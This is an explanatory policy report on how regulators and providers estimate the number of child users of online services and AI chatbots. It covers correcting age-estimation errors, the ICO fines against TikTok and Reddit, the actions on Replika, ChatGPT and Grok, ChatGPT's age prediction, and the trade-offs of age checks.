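In Ofcom's panel, 10% of 8- to 14-year-olds visited Telegram, a messaging app with a minimum age of 18. This gives one indication of how many children ignore an age limit, although some of them may not have got past the log-in page.

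Ofcom is now testing how easy it is to sign up for chatbots. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes a plan to create fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds and for adults on services including ChatGPT, Grok and Snapchat's My AI. The tests could show that a child can sign up, but not how many children do.

#### Deleted accounts and complaints

If a company deletes 500 children's accounts one year and 5,000 the next, more children may have joined, or the company may have looked harder. Some children open a new account soon after losing one, so the same child can be counted several times. The number of deletions is more informative if the company also records how many accounts it checked and how it chose them.

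A few credible complaints from parents are enough to show that some children use a chatbot, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that few do, because parents can only complain about accounts they know exist. Many parents who do know may be happy for their child to get help with homework, so a chatbot may receive fewer complaints than a dating site with the same number of child users.

The parents who complain are also unlikely to be typical. The research company Savanta found a similar problem when it asked British parents about a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. In its panel survey, 76% were in favour, compared with 91% of parents who chose to respond to the government's public consultation. People who feel strongly are more likely to come forward, so a company should not use complaints to estimate what proportion of its users are children.

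#### Advertising data

If users often click on adverts for school bags or children's games, some of them may be children, but parents and teachers click on these adverts too. A provider that shows no adverts will not have this data.

The company's statements to advertisers may be better evidence. EMARKETER suggests that marketers use Pew's figure for teenagers' use of ChatGPT when planning youth marketing budgets. If the homework chatbot's sales team included that figure in a presentation to advertisers, the company could hardly claim it had never considered teenagers part of its audience. But the presentation would not show how many teenagers used the company's own chatbot.

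#### Usage logs

Chatbot logs contain more clues about age than the records of most websites, because users write about their lives. A message that mentions a Year 6 spelling test probably comes from a child, although it could come from a parent or teacher. Activity that rises after school and falls in the holidays also suggests children, but university students follow a similar calendar.

A provider that identified children by their homework questions would miss many of them. In Ofcom's latest survey, only 53% of child users said they used chatbots for schoolwork. If the provider found 10,000 children this way, dividing by 0.53 would put the total at about 19,000. That assumes its child users behave like those in the survey and that it found every child who asked about homework, which is unlikely.

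Examining every conversation for signs that the user is a child would be intrusive. A provider that only wants to estimate the number of children could take a small random sample, remove names before studying it, and delete the results afterwards.

### Correcting the results of age-estimation software

Companies such as OpenAI use age-estimation software as a safeguard. They can also count how many users the software flags as children, but they have to correct that count for the software's mistakes.

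The software's *sensitivity* is the share of children it correctly flags. Its *specificity* is the share of adults it correctly identifies as adults. The flagged users consist of children it caught and adults it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share of children:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

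Suppose the software flags 2% of the homework chatbot's users as children, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The true share of children is 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. Out of 100,000 users, about 1,270 are children, and the software flags roughly 1,010 of them. It also flags about 990 adults, who make up almost half of the people flagged.

A small change in specificity makes a big difference:

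| Specificity | True share of children, if the software flags 2% and has a sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 0% |

With a specificity of 98%, the software would flag 2,000 people out of 100,000 even if every user were an adult. A result of 2,000 flags doesn't prove that there are no children, though, because the specificity is an estimate. If it were really 98.5%, the true share of children would be about 0.6%. If it were below 98%, the calculated share would be negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the provider's figures would have to be wrong.

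In the ICO's hypothetical social network, software flags 1 to 3% of more than 300,000 users as children. If the software flags 80% of actual children and wrongly flags 1% of adults, correcting for these errors gives a range of zero to about 7,600 children.

#### A provider with a low flagged rate

A provider can't show that it has few child users just by reporting that its software flags only 1% of accounts, because the software may be missing most of the children. If it correctly identifies 99.9% of adults (its specificity) but only 20% of children (its sensitivity), the true share of children is about 4.5%. Among a million users, there would be roughly 45,000 children, of whom the software would find about 9,000.

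Software that judges age by behaviour may miss a large share of children. A 16-year-old who asks for help with a spreadsheet looks much like an adult, and a user who has sent only two messages gives the software little evidence. A provider that relies on a low flagged rate should therefore be able to show how many children its software misses. That figure needs to come from users like the provider's own, including older teenagers, because software that can distinguish a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old may still struggle to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

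#### A regulator with a high flagged rate

A regulator can also overestimate the number of children by counting every flagged user as a child. Suppose a cautious company sets its software to flag anyone who might be under 18, and it flags 10% of users. If the software flags 80% of children (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 92% of adults unflagged (its specificity), about 2.8% of users are children. The regulator's estimate would be more than three times too high.

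Judging a company only by its number of flagged accounts would discourage caution, because the company could improve its apparent record by making its detection software less sensitive. The regulator should also ask for the software's error rates and settings. Even so, 2.8% of a large service's users could be a significant number of children.

#### Finding the error rates

To measure its software's mistakes, a provider needs to know some users' real ages. It could invite a random sample of users to prove their age, including people the software has not flagged. But children who have lied about their age have a reason to decline, so the sample may contain too few of them.

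The provider would also need a large sample. In the first example, about 250 of the 98,000 unflagged users are children, so the provider would have to check nearly 4,000 unflagged users to find ten children, even if everyone cooperated.

Complaints could provide a rough test of the software. If parents have reported 200 accounts as belonging to children and the software had already flagged 150 of them, it caught 75% of that group. Its sensitivity for all children may differ, because parents probably notice younger children's accounts more often and those accounts may be easier for the software to identify.

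### Shared accounts, logged-out users and other companies' apps

A mother might use the homework chatbot to write emails during the day and let her two children use her account in the evening. The company sees one adult account, but three people use it. The software may classify the account as an adult's because the mother writes most of the messages, so the company would still undercount children even if the software classified every account correctly.

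Younger children are especially likely to be missing from the count because they often share devices with their parents. Ofcom's 2023 pilot for its tracking study found that sharing was particularly common among children aged 8 to 10. In the main study, Ofcom looked for activity that suggested an adult might be using the device. This included using banking apps, except for GoHenry, a banking service for children. If more than 3% of visits on a device were flagged, the researchers investigated, and they contacted the parents if an adult seemed to be using it.

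A chatbot provider could look for similar changes within an account, such as tax questions in the morning and times tables after school. But it would be hard to tell an account shared with a child from one used only by a parent who helps with homework.

People who use a chatbot without logging in are even harder to count. Suppose the homework chatbot starts letting people try it without an account. It has 60,000 account holders, of whom 2% are children, and 40,000 logged-out users, of whom 10% are children. The total is 5,200 children, or 5.2% of all users, but a provider that looked only at accounts would find 1,200. A higher percentage of children among logged-out users is plausible because a child who doesn't log in doesn't have to lie about being 18.

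Counting logged-out users as separate people may count one pupil twice if they use the chatbot on a phone on the bus and a laptop at home. Surveys and device panels can count children whether or not they have accounts. A provider could combine its own figures for account holders with a survey that asks children whether they usually log in.

A developer's own figures can be misleadingly low when children use its chatbot through other companies' apps. In the Internet Matters research, 31% of children used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, almost as many as used Google Gemini (32%), according to Neowin's *Children are forming emotional bonds with AI chatbots, report says*. Ofcom's tracking software detected when a child opened Snapchat but not whether the child used My AI. It also missed the AI summaries in Google Search, which 94% of the 8- to 14-year-olds visited. The 55% who visited a standalone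 AI service are therefore only some of the children who came across AI.

Surveys can include these built-in chatbots, but children may not know which company's model they are using. A child who talks to a tutoring app might say that she uses ChatGPT, because that is the only chatbot name she knows, or that she doesn't use AI at all. A likely-access test would count her as a user of the tutoring app. Researchers should therefore ask children which apps they open, and ask the companies that built those apps which models they use.

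## What regulators have relied on in actual cases

Regulators, like providers, have difficulty finding out how many children use a service, and they have less data. The ICO made its own estimates for its two largest fines over children's privacy, against TikTok and Reddit. In cases about AI products, regulators have mostly asked whether a child could access the product, or whether the provider had considered the risks to children it knowingly allowed to use it.

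### TikTok and the 1.1 million

The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 for breaches of the UK GDPR between May 2018 and July 2020. The main breach concerned children under 13. An online service that relies on consent to use these children's data must get it from a parent. The ICO had to show that under-13s were using the app. It did not have to decide whether under-18s were likely to use it, because the events took place before the Children's code came into force.

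According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice*, TikTok's terms limited the app to people aged 13 and over. TikTok asked new users for their date of birth and turned away anyone who entered one that made them under 13, but it did not check the answers.

The ICO asked TikTok how many under-13s had accounts. TikTok replied that it could not give a number or an estimate and had never produced one, so the regulator's economists estimated the number themselves. The ICO's *Estimated TikTok users in the UK, under the age of 13* (2023) describes their method.

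The first estimate, a low one of about 150,000 under-13s on TikTok, came from the 152,978 accounts that its moderators had deleted because they suspected the users were under 13. The ICO gave this figure little weight. TikTok had acknowledged in its own documents that some under-13s' accounts were "not being banned" and that "a significant percentage of our users are underage".

Next, the ICO used a 2020 Ofcom survey that asked parents which apps their child used to post or share videos. Since nobody can post on TikTok without an account, it treated a child who posted there as an account holder. It multiplied the survey percentage by the number of children in the population and got 1.4 million account holders aged 3 to 12, or about one in six children of that age.

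Finally, they used the results of sampling tests that TikTok had run in 2021 on accounts it suspected of belonging to under-13s. These results, which TikTok called "badness scores", suggested that between 1.1 and 2.7 million under-13s had used the app in 2020.

The ICO's best estimate of 1.1 to 1.4 million account holders runs from the bottom of the sampling range to the survey figure. This estimate is equivalent to roughly 6 to 8% of the 17.7 million people in the UK who were using TikTok each month by July 2020.

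None of these sources is very good. The survey would count a child who posted from her older sister's account as an account holder, but not a child who had an account and only watched videos. The sampling tests took place after the period the fine covers. But the ICO said it wanted to understand the scale of the problem, not produce a definitive number, and the estimate seems good enough for that. Even the deleted accounts, the source most favourable to TikTok, point to a very large number of children.

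TikTok attacked the ICO's method of estimating under-age use and complained that the ICO had disregarded the number of deleted accounts. It offered no figure of its own, did not argue that the estimate was too high, and did not deny that considerable numbers of under-13s had used the app. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins calculates that the accounts TikTok deleted were less than 1% of its users and perhaps as little as 9% of its under-13s. TikTok did not randomly check for under-age users until August 2021.

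The ICO also relied on what TikTok should have known. Some senior employees had heard internal concerns about under-13s staying on the platform, and the ICO (2023) concluded that the company "ought to have been aware" of these children. That phrase describes constructive knowledge, but the ICO used it to explain why TikTok was to blame, not to decide whether the law applied. The ICO reduced its proposed fine of £27 million after dropping a separate finding about sensitive personal data, not because it had come to doubt the number of children.

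#### The appeal

TikTok's appeal has so far dealt with whether its data processing was artistic, and hardly at all with the number of children. In the UK, the ICO needs a court's permission before it can fine anyone for processing data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. TikTok argued that its processing was artistic and called an Oxford professor of the philosophy of art as an expert witness, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *TikTok Inc & Anor v Information Commissioner* (2025).

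The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument, and so did the Upper Tribunal in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), holding that helping others share art is not enough. By then both sides accepted that under-13s had entered false birthdates and used the app.

TikTok also argued that it was the innocent party because these children had misrepresented their ages. The Upper Tribunal was unimpressed. In a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *Creative differences*, it observed that TikTok had made an "operational and commercial choice not to require corroboration" of ages, and that large numbers of under-age children had used the platform as a result.

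The case has gone back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether TikTok broke the law. More than three years after the fine, no tribunal has ruled on whether the ICO's estimate was sound.

### Reddit and the 1%

In February 2026, the ICO fined Reddit £14,472,500, again under the UK GDPR. Reddit's terms banned under-13s but allowed teenagers, and the ICO found a different failure for each group.

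Reddit's terms allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use the platform, so the ICO did not need evidence that they did. It faulted Reddit for not assessing the risks to them before January 2025. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) says that the regulator's estimates "indicated that there were a large number" of under-13s on the platform, and that Reddit had no lawful basis for using their data. Until July 2025, Reddit did not check users' ages and only asked them to declare that they were over 18 before viewing adult content.

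According to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, the ICO first noticed Reddit in a 2021 risk assessment because the site had no age gate and because a guide by the phone company O2 and the NSPCC had rated it "poor" for children's safety. Neither fact shows how many children used Reddit.

Reddit came closer than TikTok to basing its defence on who its audience was. It said that under-13s were only about 1% of its users and that it had not designed the platform to appeal to children. Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* reports that the ICO rejected both points because the absolute number of children was substantial and their presence was foreseeable. The ICO had already taken this approach in its guidance on the Children's code, but here it applied it in a case with £14 million at stake.

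Reddit's minimum age also worked against it. The company argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The ICO replied that Reddit did not offer its service to under-13s, so they had no offer to accept. Reddit also could not claim a legitimate interest in using the data of people its own terms excluded. An age limit that a company doesn't enforce may therefore leave it worse off than having no limit, since it doesn't keep children out and it removes some of the legal grounds for using their data.

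Reddit has appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, so both of these large fines remain in dispute.

The ICO also fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-hosting site Imgur, £247,590 that month. Slaughter and May's *Children's privacy in focus* (2026) notes that Imgur, like Reddit, had relied on an age limit in its terms. Imgur had blocked UK users the previous September, according to RTÉ.

### Snap's risk assessment for My AI

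When the ICO investigated Snapchat's My AI chatbot in 2023, the dispute was over Snap's data protection impact assessment. Nobody disputed that teenagers used the chatbot, because Snapchat accepts users from the age of 13.

In October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI before launching its chatbot, My AI, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. Snap said the chatbot had gone through a thorough legal and privacy review. Snap later revised its risk assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case without a fine.

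When a chatbot openly admits teenagers, a regulator may therefore be able to establish immediately who uses it. Judging the quality of the risk assessment is harder. Snap ended the case by redoing its assessment, which is much cheaper than contesting a £14 million penalty. But a better assessment does not necessarily make the chatbot safer, and a regulator that checks only the document might not notice if it hasn't.

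### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against two AI services in early 2023 under the EU's GDPR. In both cases it relied on the lack of age checks and did not first establish how many children used each service.

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. Its terms banned under-13s and required under-18s to have a parent's permission, but users only had to give a name, email address and gender to open an account. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also found that Replika did not block users who said outright that they were minors, and it pointed to app store reviews in which users complained about sexual content. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data.

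Luka told the Garante that it excluded minors. In 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million and found that the age checks it had since introduced were still inadequate. The regulator relied on how easily a child could gain access and what the chatbot might say to her. That evidence reasonably supports ordering a company to fix its sign-up page, though it would be a weak basis for estimating how many children had suffered harm.

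ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, but when the Garante intervened in March 2023, OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding a question about age. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. The decision also covered the use of personal data to train the model, a lack of transparency, and a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

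The annulment of OpenAI's fine is the clearest win for a provider in any of these cases, but OpenAI did not win by disputing who used ChatGPT. Its own terms allowed users as young as 13, so it could hardly have argued that no minors used the service. Because the fine also covered several other breaches, the annulment alone does not settle whether a missing age check is enough to justify a penalty.

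### Ofcom's AI cases

Ofcom investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines in its first year of enforcing the Online Safety Act, according to *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (Green, 2026). Two investigations it opened in January 2026 concern generative AI.

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January, after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot to create and share non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Most of the investigation concerns X's duties on illegal content, but Ofcom is also examining whether X did enough to keep children away from pornography, including through age checks. X accepts users from the age of 13, so this part of the case does not depend on finding children who use the service despite being barred from it.

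Sexual images of children are evidence that the service has harmed children, but not that children use it, because the victim may never have opened X. A test based on who uses a service would not count her, but the duties on illegal content still protect her. X responded by stopping the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom's investigation was still open at the end of January.

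Three days later, Ofcom announced an investigation into Novi, the company behind the AI companion service Joi.com, as part of a wider programme on age checks for adult content. It is looking at whether Novi carried out a children's access assessment and kept a written record of it, and whether its age checks were good enough to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom can answer both questions without finding that any child used the site. If Novi never carried out the assessment, the Act treats the service as likely to be accessed by children until it does. This investigation was also open at the end of January.

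In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to have proper age checks on Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that used AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A service that publishes pornography has to keep children out whether or not any have tried to get in, so the breach did not depend on how many children used the site. The company had blocked UK visitors by the time of the fine.

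### The Federal Trade Commission and the eight states

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The questions included how the companies measured harm to children and enforced their age limits.

The FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, so they contain no finding about child users. The companies' answers are valuable because, where COPPA depends on actual knowledge, a company that has had to describe its own age data to the FTC will find it harder to claim later that it did not know it had child users.

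In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had violated their consumer protection laws "by hurting children and deceiving adults", as Levy reported. These laws protect consumers of any age, so the states probably don't have to prove first that ChatGPT is a children's service or that a certain share of its users are under 18. They must still prove harm and deception, which may be much harder than counting users. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

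### Comparing the evidence

| Case | Minimum age in the provider's terms | Main basis for concluding that children used it | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 13 | Estimate of 1.1 to 1.4 million account holders under 13 | Fine of £12.7 million; appeal continues |
| Reddit | 13 | Estimate of a "large number" under 13; teenagers allowed | Fine of £14.47 million; under appeal |
| Snap's My AI | 13 | Teenagers allowed | Closed in 2024 without a fine |
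| Replika | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | No age checks | Fine of €5 million |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 13 | No age checks; teenagers allowed | Court annulled the €15 million fine |
| Grok on X | 13 | Teenagers allowed | Open on 30 January 2026 |
| Joi.com | Adult service | None needed if the provider skipped its assessment | Open on 30 January 2026 |
| Undress.cc | Adult service | None needed | Fine of £50,000 |
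| FTC orders | Varies | No finding; the FTC asked the companies | Information-gathering only |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 13 | No finding yet | Early stage |

Regulators estimated the number of child users in two of these ten cases, those against TikTok and Reddit. Neither estimate has yet been upheld in a full appeal, so neither number is proven. In Italy, the Garante twice treated the lack of age checks as sufficient. Ofcom's two cases about adult services also depend on access controls, although the law there largely removes the need to infer anything about users.

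User numbers seem to matter most when a regulator sets the size of a fine. The ICO considered the number of children affected when it set Reddit's penalty. A provider with a credible low estimate of its child users may therefore pay less, even if the estimate does not exempt it from the law.

#### Is a weak age check good evidence?

Ofcom found in 2026 that nine in ten children aged 8 to 12 use services with a minimum age of 13, according to Decision Marketing's *Ofcom slams TikTok and YouTube online safety failings* (2026). When an international group of privacy regulators examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children, its testers got past the age checks on 72% of them, most often where the site relied on users to state their own age.

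The regulators' testers showed that a child could get past the checks on sites children already used. The same finding would be much weaker evidence that children use an obscure service.

British regulators have nevertheless moved towards a general presumption. According to Addleshaw Goddard's analysis, a March 2026 joint statement by the ICO and Ofcom requires a service without highly effective age checks to assume that minors are using it. Taken literally, this would include the retirement forum that Ofcom's guidance allows to answer "no" without checking anyone's age. The presumption makes sense for large social networks, but the Online Safety Act still lets a provider rebut it with evidence about its users and content.

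#### Has any provider won by showing that children were absent?

No provider has done so in any of these cases. TikTok did not try, and Reddit lost after making a different claim, that it had few users under 13. Snap and OpenAI got better results, but both openly allowed teenagers to use their services.

This record probably makes the defence look harder than it is. Regulators choose services that children are known to like and whose age checks are obviously poor. They are unlikely to investigate a provider with a few dozen child users, or one whose checks work. If they do, the provider may be able to satisfy them with a letter, and nobody publishes a decision. The cases therefore provide much more evidence about why the defence fails than about what would make it convincing.

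The method the ICO used against TikTok would be hard to use on the homework chatbot, because hardly any parents in a national survey would name it. The regulator would have to ask for the company's logs, its deleted accounts and the results of any sampling. The company could reply, as TikTok did, that it had never estimated how many of its users were under 13, but then it would have no figure of its own to counter the regulator's. If it had sampled its users and found that 1% were under 13, it would be in Reddit's position, where the estimate would not spare it a fine but might reduce the amount.

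## After children are found: exclude them or protect everyone

A provider that knows children use its service can keep them out, give every user the protections meant for children, or work out which users are children and treat them differently. The law sometimes requires one of these options, as in the UK, where pornography sites must keep children out. Most other providers can choose, and their choice affects who bears the burden.

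### Who pays for each response

Suppose the homework chatbot has 38,000 child users a month and its provider decides to exclude them. A tick-box won't keep them out, so the provider has to check everybody's age, including the office workers'. The children lose a tutor, and some will move to another chatbot that may have weaker safeguards. The provider avoids having to build a version for teenagers and keep testing its safety.

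If the provider protects everyone instead, it doesn't need to know anybody's age, and children who lie about their age are still protected. Some protections would inconvenience adults more than others. Few office workers would mind if the chatbot stopped storing their location, but a novelist would mind if it refused to write a murder scene, as would a nurse if it refused to discuss overdoses. The provider also has to decide what age of child to design for, because a chatbot suitable for a nine-year-old would often be useless to a 17-year-old.

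Sorting users by age avoids this problem. The gaming platform Roblox, which admits children from the age of five, uses age checks to limit children's chats to trusted friends and users in similar age groups, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). But a provider that sorts its users has to maintain more than one version of its service and will put some people in the wrong one.

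Some services check ages only when a user tries to open adult content. Ofcom studied five social media services that do this and found that 2 to 5% of their UK users completed a check each month from July to November 2025. A chatbot could similarly ask for proof of age before it writes erotica. This kind of check is much harder to use against emotional dependence, because dependence can develop over weeks of ordinary conversation.

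### How age checks work and how children get round them

Photo ID matching compares a passport or driving licence with a live image of the user. The document gives a date of birth, so this method can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A child may try a false document or hold up a photograph of an adult. Ofcom therefore tells services to use liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera.

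Facial age estimation works out a person's age from a selfie, without an ID document. Its margin of error is a few years (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*), so it is unreliable for anyone close to 18. Ofcom recommends adding a "challenge age", as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. With a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old whom the software takes for 22 has to pass a second check, but so does an actual 22-year-old.

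Other methods rely on existing records. A bank can confirm a customer's age, and a credit card suggests that its holder is an adult, although a child might borrow a parent's card.

An operating system or app store could also pass a user's age to every app, as California's age signals do. This would save people from repeated checks, but one mistake would give the wrong age to every app that relied on the signal. Ofcom plans to report on age assurance in app stores by January 2027.

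Inferring age from behaviour requires no action from the user, but it takes time. Ofcom expects services to protect users from harmful content until the software identifies them as adults, even if they have said they are over 18. The ICO accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, but not as a substitute for one.

Ofcom collected data from 32 services: 19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating. The sample isn't representative, but it shows which methods these companies use.

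| Method | Share of services offering it | Share of users it classed as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | 91% | 58% |
| Photo ID matching | 84% | 73% |
| Digital identity service | 38% | 51% |
| Credit card | 34% | 40% |
| Email-based estimation | 22% | 56% |
| Mobile network check | 9% | 44% |
| Bank record | 6% | 96% |

The last column does not measure accuracy. Credit card checks classed only 40% of users as adults, but this does not mean that the other 60% were children. Some methods are harder to complete than others, and the methods also attract different people.

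Dating apps provide a better test, because no children should get in. In December 2025, five months after the children's safety duties took effect, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May. The December panel included only 118 teenagers of this age, so the real share could have changed by several percentage points. Some visitors may have got no further than the age check, but they spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, so others probably got in.

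Of the users they had checked, the dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% as children. Given the panel data, this more likely means that the services rarely noticed the teenagers who had got through than that the checks worked. Two of the four services had no liveness detection, and several used facial estimation without a challenge age. They have since begun to fix both problems.

### The first six months of widespread checks in Britain

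The 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom calls its findings from this period early, and they differ a lot between industries.

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK checked ages, ten blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither. Almost half of the pornography services that 8- to 14-year-olds visited in Ofcom's tracking study had no age checks. One boy tried many services for less than a minute each before staying on one without an age check.

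Adults also seem to have moved to services without age checks. Traffic fell sharply on pornography services that introduced checks, while one service without them grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000. Ofcom concluded that age checks work on individual services when companies use them properly, but don't yet work across the industry. Chatbot users could likewise move to a competitor that doesn't check ages.

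Few children say they get round the checks with a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. In Ofcom's survey, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used one in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The true figure may be higher, since children may not want to admit it.

Age checks have made little difference to what children report seeing on social media. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties took effect. Failures in age checks explain only part of this, because a service can correctly identify a 13-year-old and still recommend harmful videos to her.

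Four of the social media services relied on age inference. Ofcom warned that such systems may have missed many children, because some services' counts of users they treated as children were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates of how many children used them. Ofcom's estimates include people who were not logged in, whom the services generally left out, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable.

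The checks themselves are cheap. Ofcom put the median cost at about 6p per check, and most of the companies that reported set-up costs gave figures in the tens of thousands of pounds. Losing visitors can cost a company much more, especially if it depends on advertising. The effect on adults is less clear, because only six services could say how many appeals they had upheld.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

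OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their usage changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the software may also use the general topics they discuss. The software's prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at signup.

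If the software's estimate of a user's age is uncertain, or it doesn't have enough information, OpenAI defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT. Since August 2026, that version has been ChatGPT for Teens, which is also used for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It restricts content such as graphic violence, romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting, and shows no advertisements.

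If the software moves an adult into the teen version, they keep their account and receive an email about verifying their age. They can verify it through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age.

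Mistaking a child for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse. A 14-year-old classified as an adult has little reason to complain, and her parents can't verify her age for her, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

OpenAI acknowledges in its help pages that age prediction "is not perfect", but it gives no error rates there. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The software may have improved since then.

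This figure doesn't measure how many adults the software treats as children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who worry that proving their age will invade their privacy, but complaints don't provide an error rate. Without one, it is impossible to tell how well the software balances the two kinds of mistake.

Independent testers found a more basic problem in October 2026. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, they registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts may behave differently from real teenagers' accounts, and the software relies partly on long-term patterns. But it's reasonable to expect ChatGPT to at least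 ask for proof of age when a user clearly says she is 13.

The institute also found that, after the teen version launched, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. So putting a child in the right version doesn't guarantee her safety. Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote about the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version.

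If OpenAI enforced such a ban with its existing software, it would exclude teenagers who were honest about their age, while many who registered as adults would keep the adult version. An effective ban would need stronger age checks, probably for adults too.

Other general-purpose services also distinguish children from adults. Google and Bing apply more protective search settings to users they infer to be children, and Snap has told Ofcom that it will introduce highly effective age checks for all UK users of Snapchat, which includes My AI.

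### The trade-off between the two errors

A chatbot might have 100 million adult users and 10 million child users. If its software wrongly treats 3% of the adults as minors, three million people must prove their age or accept a restricted service. If it also misses 12% of the children, 1.2 million children get the adult version.

The provider can make the software more or less cautious. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how reducing one error increases the other.

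| Setting | Adults treated as minors | Children treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 million (1%) | 2.5 million (25%) |
| Middle | 3 million (3%) | 1.2 million (12%) |
| Strict | 10 million (10%) | 0.5 million (5%) |
| Protect everyone | 100 million (100%) | None |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting protects 1.3 million more children and affects two million more adults, or about 1.5 adults for each child. Moving from the middle to the strict setting affects ten more adults for each additional child it protects.

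Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the adults lose and what the children would otherwise encounter. Having to take a selfie is a small burden if it keeps children away from sexual role play, but a large one if it only spares them mild swearing. At 6p each, checks for three million adults would cost only £180,000. But if 2% of those adults couldn't complete any of the available checks, 60,000 would be stuck with the restricted service.

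### Privacy and access

Age checks can link a person's identity to things they would rather keep private, such as visits to a pornography site or a conversation about depression. In Ofcom's survey of people who had viewed pornography online, eight in ten said they would be uncomfortable proving their age with a credit card.

The European Commission prefers to have an outside body check users' ages and tell the service only the result. This is better than giving a passport to every website, but users still have to trust an organisation they may never have heard of. Age inference doesn't require a passport, but it analyses the habits of adults whose age nobody has any reason to doubt. ChatGPT users can stop this by verifying their age with Persona, but they then have to hand over a different kind of personal data. Lawmakers had similar concerns about extra data collection when they wrote Article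 28(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act.

Some people don't have the documents an age check may require. Stanciuc reports Ofcom's estimate that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID. VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) says 150,000 people of that age have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Offering several methods helps them only if those methods don't all depend on the same documents.

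Excluding children also raises a concern about their right to seek and receive information under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A 15-year-old who can't talk to her parents about contraception, or about violence at home, might find it easier to ask a chatbot. If the provider bans her, she loses that option. A teen version could preserve it, as long as its filters can distinguish questions about sexual health from requests for erotica.

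People who favour exclusion can reply that a right to information is not a right to use a particular product, especially one that may fail to detect that a user is in crisis. This is a good reason to keep children away from a dangerous companion chatbot until its provider fixes it, but a much less convincing reason to keep them away from a low-risk homework helper.

### When exclusion is cheaper

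Providers may also exclude children to save money. A 6p age check could cost much less than building a teen version, testing it and adding parental controls. Under California's Adam's Law, excluding children removes many of a provider's duties.

Some companies have withdrawn from the UK, including ten of the most popular pornography services and Imgur, the image-hosting site that the ICO fined. When a company withdraws, adults lose access along with children.

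On the other hand, many companies want young users, who may become paying customers later. OpenAI, Snap and Roblox all sort their users by age instead of excluding everyone under 18. But these are large companies that can afford to maintain a service for teenagers. A small firm with a few thousand child users who bring in little money has much less reason to do so.

Regulators can make exclusion less attractive by requiring little of low-risk services. The operator of the ICO's hypothetical sewing website, for example, doesn't have to check ages or take further steps, so it has no reason to keep schoolchildren out.

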